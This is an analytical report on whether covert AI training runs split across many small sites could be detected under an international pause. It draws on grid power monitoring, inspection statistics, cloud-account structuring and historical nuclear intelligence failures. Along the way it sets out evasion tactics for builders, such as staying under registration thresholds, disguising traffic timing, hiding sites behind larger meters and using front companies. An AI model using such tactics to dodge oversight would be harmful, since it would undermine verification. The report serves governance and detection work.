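DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, gets around the problem by letting sites train separately between updates. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes how each site trains its own complete copy of the model for a number of steps, then calculates how much the copy's weights have changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to a shared model, and start again from there. Doing this every 20 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic to a twentieth.

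Sites can also compress what they send. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Covenant-72B, a recent training run over the internet, compressed its exchanges by a factor of 146 with hardly any loss of quality. With that much compression, sending the 182 gigabytes would take less than two minutes.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of DiLoCo, developed at Google, that keeps training when some sites are slow or broken. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a test in which this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. Shutting down a few sites would therefore slow a covert run that used this method, but not stop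 it.

### What splitting a run costs

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman wrote a simulator to see what a builder could train if every site stayed below that size, the sites had ordinary 100-megabit connections, and the run could take up to two years.

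Splitting a run across sites wastes compute. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes 2 to 10% of the compute in the runs Rahman modelled. Compressing the data they exchange wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies usually wastes far more. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies descend parallel valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. With many sites, the loss from averaging alone can leave as little as 15% of the compute useful.

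Memory causes a further loss. Each site normally has to hold the whole model, so a small site can hold only a small model. The builder ends up training that small model for much longer than is efficient. Rahman's estimate is therefore

useful compute = operations performed × distribution efficiency × model-size penalty.

For a run of nominally 10²⁵ FLOP on 34 sites, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A distribution efficiency of 0.37 reduces this to 10²⁵, and a model-size penalty of about 0.63 reduces it further to 6.4 × 10²⁴, so the builder wastes roughly three quarters of the work.

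| Nominal run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Run in one data centre that gives equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last row costs over 120 times as much as the second, for a model equivalent to one trained with about three times as much compute. The high cost is only partly reassuring, because the last row depends heavily on the slow connections. In Rahman's simulator, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3,082 sites at 10 megabits per second, 34 at 100 megabits and 16 at one gigabit. Rahman points out that a faster connection would add almost nothing to the bill, since each site contains hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips.

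All of these estimates are long extrapolations. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman thinks the extrapolations mostly underestimate what a builder could do, but also assumes the builder has plenty of fresh data, which may be too optimistic. The finding that small sites can pass 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP seems fairly solid, but the costs at 10²⁶ FLOP are much less certain.

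### Adding a memory limit

Rahman's work exposed a gap in MIRI's draft, which measured clusters only by computing speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips come to just under 16 H100-equivalents, so a builder would not have to register them, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, about three times as much as 16 H100s. The builder could use them to train a much larger model at each site.

Under the fix announced in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register any cluster that exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, this cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and a builder needs about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality. MIRI's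 announcement said the change "nearly doubles" the cost, but Rahman's full paper, published a month later, put the increase at roughly 50% for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

The new limit does not affect some of the cheapest runs. The two sites in the first row of the table already comply because they have 16 H100s each, and the 16 sites that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP over gigabit connections also comply. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters if the memory limit proves too weak, but notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A limit of four chips, for example, would cover many ordinary research machines.

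Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a training run spread over many small sites. Rahman finds that a site could take part in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, less than an average American household's connection can carry. The traffic would be encrypted, and the builder could vary its timing to resemble almost any other kind of traffic.

### Looking for the electricity

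A small site still needs a lot of power for its size. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied whether an electricity grid could reveal sites of 16 H100 chips in the United States. Each chip draws about 1 kilowatt once its share of the server is included, and cooling adds about 60%:

16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW.

An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much power as roughly 20 homes. Parshall concludes that a builder could hardly hide such a site in a house. The load is less unusual among businesses, since about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

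As with larger data centres, the better clue is constant power demand. Most businesses close at night, so their average demand is about half their peak, while a training site's average is close to its peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, Parshall found only six where the average was typically above 90% of the peak. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would look like a training site, and inspectors could visit every one. The builder could switch the chips off at night to look more like an office, but would then need twice as many sites.

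Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts each. BC Hydro installed smart meters, and later used about 9,000 measuring points on its lines to compare the electricity entering each area with what customers' meters recorded. It cut the theft by more than 80%.

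BC Hydro's success in reducing electricity theft is a limited precedent for finding a secret training site. Theft had been falling for years before the utility began comparing the power supplied along its lines with the power metered, so the smart meters probably account for most of the decline. More importantly, the comparison detects only electricity that nobody pays for. A training site that pays its bills would leave no gap between the two figures, although its steady load would show on its own meter. If the site were inside a factory and drew power through the factory's meter, neither method would find it. BC Hydro also had a strong reason to investigate because it was losing about $100 million a year. A utility has no such reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

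Parshall also tested whether instruments could recognise training by the way its power use rises and falls with each step. On recordings from a university campus, a detector usually found this pattern when the site drew from only one of a power line's three phases, but mostly missed it when the site spread its load evenly over all three. False alarms are the bigger obstacle. The target was about one a day on each line, and the United States has about 200,000 local lines, so monitoring them all at that rate would produce around six million a month.

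### How many buildings to inspect

Parshall proposes random inspections as a fallback for finding sites hidden behind a larger customer's meter. He assumes that a hidden site would be noticed if it added more than a fifth to its host's load, so a host must use at least 128 kilowatts on average to hide one. About 235,000 American sites use that much. At one gigabit per second and without the memory limit, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 of them for two years.

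The inspectors do not have to find all 130. Suppose they visit a fraction *p* of the possible hosts. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all 130 escape with probability (1 − *p*)¹³⁰. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05. In general,

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d,

where *k* is the number of inspections over the two years, *N* the number of possible hosts, *g* the desired chance of success, *S* the number of hidden sites and *d* the chance that a visit to the right building finds the chips. With *d* equal to 1,

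k = 235,000 × [1 − 0.05^(1/130)] ≈ 235,000 × 0.0228 ≈ 5,350,

or about 2,700 a year. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so this is quite feasible.

Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. The next table applies the formula to runs of different sizes. The site counts are Parshall's, except for the count of two in the first row, which comes from Rahman's simulation.

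| Training run (FLOP) | Hidden sites | Share of hosts to inspect | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 78% | about 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 21% | about 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 | 2.3% | about 2,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,300 | 0.23% | about 270 |

The search is therefore least practical at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that MIRI's draft would set. MIRI's memory limit helps inspectors with larger runs. It raises the number of sites needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run from about 130 to about 300 and cuts the inspections to fewer than 1,200 a year. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it raises the number of sites only from 13 to 15.

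These counts are optimistic for two reasons. Inspectors may not recognize a rack that looks like an ordinary server, and if they miss it on half of their visits, they need twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that power data would reveal every site that adds more than a fifth to its host's load. The simple screening method he tried missed 17 to 26% of these sites, which roughly doubles the number of buildings to consider. Together, the two problems roughly quadruple the number of inspections, to around 11,000 a year for a 10²⁶ run and nearly 100,000 for a 10²⁵ run.

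The 95% chance of discovery is for the full two years, and by then the model would be finished. With 2,700 inspections a year, the chance is about 52% after six months and 77% after a year. A builder could leave less time for detection by using more sites to finish sooner. Two years is roughly the longest run worth starting if an agreement has greatly slowed AI progress. At today's pace, Rahman puts the limit at about four and a half months, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Finishing in that time would take about 700 sites instead of 130. By the formula, the chance of discovery before completion would stay about the same, because there would be about five times as many sites for a fifth of the time, but the watcher would have much less time to act on a discovery.

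### How much 10²⁶ FLOP buys

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer large for a leading AI company. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured the capacity of the largest data centre at the time in GPT-4 training runs, each of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 such runs a month, that data centre could have done in about a week what Parshall's 130 sites would do in two years.

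A run large enough to compete with the leading companies would need many more small sites, and random inspections would easily find it. Epoch AI also notes that the final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model, because developers run many experiments first. A covert builder would need extra sites for these experiments unless it had stolen the results.

But the size of run that matters keeps falling. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods currently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 10²⁵ run in two years would achieve nearly as much as a 10²⁶ run today, and finding it would take about nine times as many inspections. MIRI's agreement aims to stop research into better methods, though Rahman assumes efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under it.

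### When cheating pays

The right number of inspections depends on what it takes to deter the builder. Parshall borrows a condition from the theory of inspections. If *P* is the builder's own estimate of the chance of getting caught, a rational builder cheats only if

P × penalty < (1 − P) × gain, or equivalently P < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter a builder whose gain equals the penalty, but a builder whose gain is 19 times the penalty breaks even at 95%. Raising the target from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections and deters builders whose gain is up to 99 times the penalty.

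A 95% chance of being caught might well deter a company whose directors could go to prison. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war might value it at far more than 19 times any likely sanctions, and then the same chance would not deter it. This comparison also assumes that a builder who gets caught loses the gain. Police can seize a company's chips, but a government may carry on after it is caught. If it can still finish the project, even certain discovery deters it only if the penalty is larger than the gain.

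### When the builder is a government

Parshall says his results apply to the domestic case, where the watcher can trust the meters, and he leaves off-grid power for later work. The results suit a government looking for a secretive company on its own territory. A government hiding its own project controls the utility, can edit the records before anyone else sees them, and can put chips in barracks or ministries with their own generators. Foreign inspectors could install their own meters at substations, but the state that its rivals worry about most probably wouldn't agree to this.

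Random inspections would also be much rarer. Rahman's precedent for short-notice visits is the 18 a year that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear facilities. If inspectors made 18 random visits a year in a country with as many possible hosts as the United States, their chance of finding at least one of 130 sites over two years would be about 2%.

Such a government would also have no reason to limit itself to 16 chips per site. If it only needs to avoid detection by satellite, it can build sites of about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of top speed, about 145 of these sites could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, or about 290 if splitting the run wasted half the work. Even 290 sites would use fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for worldwide.

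Nobody has shown that distributed training works at this scale, which is about 1,000 times that of Covenant-72B. But a government could lay its own fibre between sites, and larger sites avoid much of the waste in Rahman's simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, outsiders could lose within a decade the ability to detect leading training runs physically. They may lose it sooner for runs by a government that can build 300 medium-sized sites.

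Rahman rates six countermeasures, none of them "high" against a state. A chip registry with location checks, the memory limit and short-notice inspections each get "medium". Whistleblower programmes get "high" against private builders but "low" against a state, because they cannot easily reach insiders in another country, even though hundreds of sites need many technicians who might talk. The registry seems the most useful against a state, since splitting a run wastes compute and so takes more chips. But current chips lack the built-in features outsiders would need to check their location.

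### Runs split across cloud providers

A builder could also rent chips abroad, where its government does not control the records. Cloud companies can calculate how much compute each customer uses, but a customer can divide a run among several accounts or companies so that each part stays below the reporting limit. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that auditors could catch this practice only if cloud companies shared information.

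*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud companies look for split-up training runs by recording each job's total operations, speed and internal data traffic, and flagging any job that might be training. They would then add up the operations in a customer's flagged jobs, whether the jobs ran one after another or side by side while exchanging data. If the total passed the limit, someone would investigate. A customer could disguise a job with fake activity, but the training would still need the same number of operations. The method relies on fewer than ten companies being able to host a leading training run, and on all of them checking customers' identities and sharing records.

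Seferis and Fist acknowledged that their method fails if the parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely, partly because exchanges 1,000 times smaller than usual would still be large and regular enough to notice. Rahman's finding that small sites need less than 40 megabits per second, and that the builder can disguise the timing, weakens their argument. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so a government that rented through 20 front companies would look like 20 customers unless identity checks revealed who was behind them.

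## How outsiders misjudged the German, Soviet and Iraqi bomb programmes

An outsider who found every hidden chip would still have to judge how close the project was to completion. Governments have had to make that judgement about secret nuclear weapons programmes since 1942, and historians can now compare many of their estimates with the builders' records. The Allies feared that Germany was close to a bomb when its programme had hardly begun. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviet bomb would arrive years later than it did. It later underestimated one Iraqi programme and reported another that did not exist.

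An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A builder makes plutonium by running uranium fuel in a reactor and then chemically separating the plutonium from the used fuel. Enriching uranium to this level means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 far above the 0.7% found in nature. Both routes need large plants and a lot of time, so the date of a first bomb depends mostly on when the builder has enough material.

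Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, give the figures for plutonium. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6.3 kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor would therefore need

6,300 ÷ (0.75 × 100) = 84 days

of steady running, plus the time for chemical separation. A watcher who knew the reactor's power and when it started could work out the earliest date for a bomb to within some months. In practice the watchers usually did not know whether there was a reactor at all.

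### Germany, 1942 to 1945

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the University of Chicago's part of the American bomb project, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. Compton assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier.

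The few known facts were consistent with this. German scientists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Germany had also banned uranium exports, captured a good supply of uranium in Belgium, and taken over a Norwegian plant that was the world's largest producer of heavy water, which some reactors need.

Compton was right that the Germans had seen the same possibilities, but they had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could not manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The German nuclear programme cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the American project cost about $2 billion. When Germany surrendered, its scientists were still trying to build a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans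 had done in December 1942.

Historians still argue about whether the German project was a bomb programme. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the answer depends on what counts as trying to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues think the Germans never started a bomb programme, because the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and nobody asked them to. After Germany surrendered, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima, and the transcripts show that they understood very little about nuclear weapons. A spy who befriended one of them in 1943 could not have learned how many years they were from a bomb, because the scientists did not know.

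By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress towards a bomb. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, it could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, and it saw no sign of work on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he called the British evidence "indirect and negative", and refused to rely on it until someone had explained away the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

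Groves had a point, because a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a real project. But a bomb project should have been fairly easy to detect. By the end of the war, the American uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using close to 1% of US electricity, and the whole project had employed an estimated 485,000 people. Wellerstein remarks that once the Americans had seen how large and detectable their own project had become, they would have had to imagine the Germans performing miracles. However, German intelligence apparently had no idea the American plants existed, so a bad enough intelligence service can miss even a project of that size. Groves also had a reason to keep the question open, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything his own project did.

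The Alsos mission settled the matter. It was a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe, looking for German laboratories, papers and physicists. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, suited the job because he was a Dutch-born nuclear physicist who knew many of the people he was looking for. He also knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him.

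In November 1944 the Alsos team found papers at the University of Strasbourg showing that the German work had not got beyond research. It also inspected laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity, which a large reactor might have released. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time, but even he wanted more confirmation. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when Alsos seized most of the German uranium. That April, according to NIST, the American standards agency, the team found a failed reactor experiment in the village of Haigerloch.

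The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later view that the mission succeeded only because it reached the important places before anyone could remove or alter the evidence. An invading army had made that possible. Even so, the belief that Germany was close to a bomb has persisted. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, still described Heisenberg as "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, although the evidence from Alsos contradicts this.

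### The Soviet Union, 1946 to 1949

After the war the United States broke up much of the organisation that had watched Germany. Houghton argues that American leaders saw no need to hurry because they assumed a Soviet bomb was years away. An office of the newly founded CIA, and later a joint committee of several agencies, had the job of estimating when the Soviets would have a bomb. Steury follows the estimates over three years.

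| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Likeliest date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest projected date and nearly four years before the most likely one. According to Steury, further analysis had made the projections "more precise but less accurate".

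The last row comes from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July. The State Department (1949) circulated it with a covering note that called it the committee's first estimate in which reliable intelligence backed up what had been educated guesses. The note also said that military planners put "a premium on being safe", so the estimate assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, but the date it predicted for a Soviet bomb was still far too late.

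The new intelligence was partly to blame. It included definite proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale, but not even a rumour that they had the other material they could have used, graphite pure enough for a reactor. The committee did not rule out a graphite reactor, but it calculated that the Soviets could not make enough plutonium with heavy water alone before mid-1951. But according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals.

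Another, better clue was that the Soviets appeared to have completed a chemical plant with the features of a plutonium extraction plant, which nobody needs until a reactor has made plutonium. The State Department's note suggested that analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

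Analysts had explained away a stronger sign two years earlier. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

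The CIA calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts believed from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for this. In a June 1947 report, they noted that the calcium seemed to point to two large reactors but that the known ore could not support them, and concluded that the programme was "not proceeding well". The Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals that the surveys had missed. The analysts had treated a guess about supply as a hard limit and used it to dismiss a direct observation. Someone counting a rival's AI chips could make the same mistake by trusting a production estimate over evidence that the rival has more.

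The other main error was to estimate Soviet progress from American progress. Hillenkoetter (1948), the director of the CIA, told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that the agency still had to project the Soviet date from American, British and Canadian experience. Newspapers did the same. *Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim* (1949), printed four weeks before the first Soviet test, quoted a *New York Times* correspondent who allowed the Soviets seven years from August 1945 to reach the point of the first American test. But the Soviets knew that a bomb could work, and had captured German specialists to help them. Their spies in the American project also saved them a year or two, according to Burr (2009), the editor of a collection of the declassified records. The CIA still believed until at least 1950 that espionage had not helped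 them.

Hillenkoetter's memorandum also included inside information that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947. This may well have been true, but a leader can be angry about delays whether a project is two years from success or ten, so the report was little help in judging how close the Soviets were to a bomb.

The United States learned of the test through a system for detecting nuclear explosions, which it had decided to build independently of all these estimates. Work on the system began in 1947, and an interim version was running routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the test. On 3 September, filters on a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111.

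Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveillance* (1949), sent to Truman on 9 September, listed four possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from an American plutonium plant, or waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano north of Japan had been active on 2 September. Over the next two weeks, planes collected more samples, the British sent up their own flights, and the US Navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington. The particles were fresh fission products. The laboratories could tell from their mixture that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by uranium and had exploded in the last days of August.

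The system worked well despite 111 false alarms and only one success, because a decisive second test was available. Each alarm required some flights and laboratory work, and chemical analysis could then distinguish a bomb from a volcano. People watching for secret AI projects have many ways to raise an alarm but no follow-up test that is as conclusive.

Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Three days earlier, a CIA office out of touch with the scientific work had issued a paper repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, which is roughly true only if the error is measured from the agency's earliest possible date rather than its most probable one.

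The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, written in October 1949, inferred from the debris that at least one Soviet reactor must have been making plutonium since about October 1948. But debris from one explosion could not reveal how many more bombs the Soviets had. Also in October 1949, Air Force intelligence credited them with the ability to deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. According to Burr, this had little to do with the real situation, since the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951.

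### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it where it should have been. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The checks therefore gave good assurance that Iraq's declarations were accurate, but almost none that Iraq had declared everything.

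Intelligence agencies could look beyond the buildings Iraq had declared, but they missed most of its programme too. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, records that the American target list had two nuclear sites when the air war began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty, sixteen of which they described as main facilities.

Western agencies misjudged Iraq's programme largely because it used a method that nobody expected. Iraq separated uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets, which bend the path of the lighter isotope slightly more. The United States had used this method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, then abandoned it as wasteful and published much of the design. Western agencies watched mainly for purchases of parts for gas centrifuges, the modern method, but Iraq could make many of its magnet parts at home. At Tarmiya,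 the main plant, the builders put up no security fence and buried the power cables, so the site didn't look like an enrichment plant in satellite images.

After the war, the UN Security Council made Iraq accept much more intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme, but a defector described the magnets. On 28 June 1991, inspectors near Fallujah photographed lorries carrying away large pieces of them while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work nine days later.

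The IAEA concluded in its October 1997 report to the Security Council that Iraq had not produced a nuclear weapon, but had been at or close to success in several areas, including enriching uranium with magnets and making the explosive parts of a bomb. The date at which it might have had a weapon depended on a crash effort, begun after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, to extract the enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months. Inspectors learned of this plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Anyone who estimated the date of an Iraqi bomb from the progress of the secret plants would have missed this shortcut, which relied on uranium that the IAEA had already counted.

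### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The main physical evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, which Iraq already made from tubes of the same alloy and size.

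A country that makes rockets from such tubes will order more of them whether or not it also wants a bomb, so the order was only weak evidence of a bomb programme.

Inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 had better evidence. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Less than two weeks before the invasion, its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

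The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. The group also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, so he was evasive partly to hide Iraq's weakness, although analysts had assumed he was hiding weapons.

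An American presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraqi weapons. By its account, analysts began by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had before 1991, and attributed the lack of evidence to good concealment. This is a mistake even if the assumption is reasonable, because finding nothing cannot make it more likely that a project exists. If the search had no chance of detecting the project, the probability should stay the same.

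The commission found a subtler error in the work on chemical weapons. Analysts saw more and more suspicious activity at Iraqi sites during 2002 and concluded that production had restarted. But American satellites had also begun to photograph those sites much more often, so they would have recorded more movements even if nothing on the ground had changed. Anyone who starts watching a data centre more closely because it looks suspicious could likewise mistake an increase in observations for an increase in activity.

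According to Lord Butler's 2004 official review of British intelligence, the failure to detect how far Iraq had got before 1991 contributed to the later overestimate. Analysts were afraid of underestimating Iraq again, and their worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became the accepted view.

### The hall under the mountain at Natanz

Satellite images have improved enormously since then, and a 2021 study used them to try to predict when Iran would finish a hall for assembling centrifuges inside a mountain near Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021) describes how a Stanford University team, which included the imagery analyst Allison Puccioni, used software to count vehicles in 84 images taken between May 2018 and May 2021.

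The team used the vehicles to date the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, about as precisely as one image every two weeks allows. The number of vehicles then rose ninefold over three months and fell in the spring of 2021. The builders had also hardened the roads and laid out a new car park. From all this, the team concluded that the builders had mostly finished the structure. Puccioni thought centrifuge assembly might begin 18 months to two years later, but said this depended on how much equipment Iran installed inside.

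The qualification concerned what satellites could not see. Vehicles outside a tunnel can show that people are working, but not which machines have arrived, whether the machines work, or whether the builder is short of parts. Even the drop in vehicles that spring was ambiguous. The builders might have finished digging, but the drop might also have come from the long Iranian new year holidays in March or the sabotage of the main Natanz plant that April.

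The forecast date, between late 2022 and mid-2023, seems to have been too early. The Associated Press reported in May 2023, from newer satellite images, that Iran was still tunnelling into the mountain, and the *Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that construction was continuing. The forecast is hard to score exactly because no inspector had been inside. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said in 2025 that Iran would not tell him what the tunnels were for.

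The hall was also a poor guide to what Iran could do. In 2022 Iran moved a workshop for centrifuge parts into an existing underground building at Natanz, so it did not have to wait for the mountain hall. An outside observer of an AI project could date a new data centre to the week and still misjudge the project if the builder had rented chips elsewhere or found a method that needed fewer of them.

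### Which of these signs an AI project would leave

Fissile material was the most useful sign in these cases, partly because it leaves physical traces. Goudsmit's team tested river water for them, and filters on a plane could pick them up from a test thousands of kilometres away. Training an AI model leaves no comparable traces. The chips are the same afterwards as before, and their owner can delete the records of what the chips ran.

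A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so an observer who knows the rate of production can work out the earliest date a bomb could be ready. Nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence needs, and the number falls as methods improve. Even an outsider who had measured a covert project's compute perfectly would know how fast the project was working, but not how much work was left.

Nuclear weapons programmes and AI projects are most alike in their reliance on special equipment. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker was fairly optimistic about verification for AI development that relies on thousands of highly specialised chips. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those already managed in nuclear arms control. States would need secure and affordable ways to check what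 chips have been used for without exposing their owners' secrets. They would also need to set up a basic inspection system early, even an incomplete one, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

Baker's conclusion is about states that have agreed to inspections, so it is less reassuring for a government watching a rival from outside. To that government, AI chips are more like Iraq's aluminium tubes than the calcium from Bitterfeld. That much pure calcium was almost certainly for uranium, but a company might buy 100,000 AI chips to run a chatbot. If training runs can be spread over many small sites, as Rahman's simulations suggest, the chips will also become harder to find.

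An AI project also has no equivalent of the radioactive debris from a nuclear test. A developer can test a finished model inside the building where it was trained, and outsiders will learn the result only if someone tells them or the developer uses the model in a way they notice.

Discovering a superintelligence late would probably also matter more than discovering a bomb late. The United States detected the first Soviet bomb test five days after it took place and confirmed it within three weeks. It then had years to respond, because the Soviets had to make plutonium for each further bomb and did not begin producing bombs in quantity until 1953. The builder of a superintelligence, however, could copy the model weights onto every suitable chip it owned within days of finishing.

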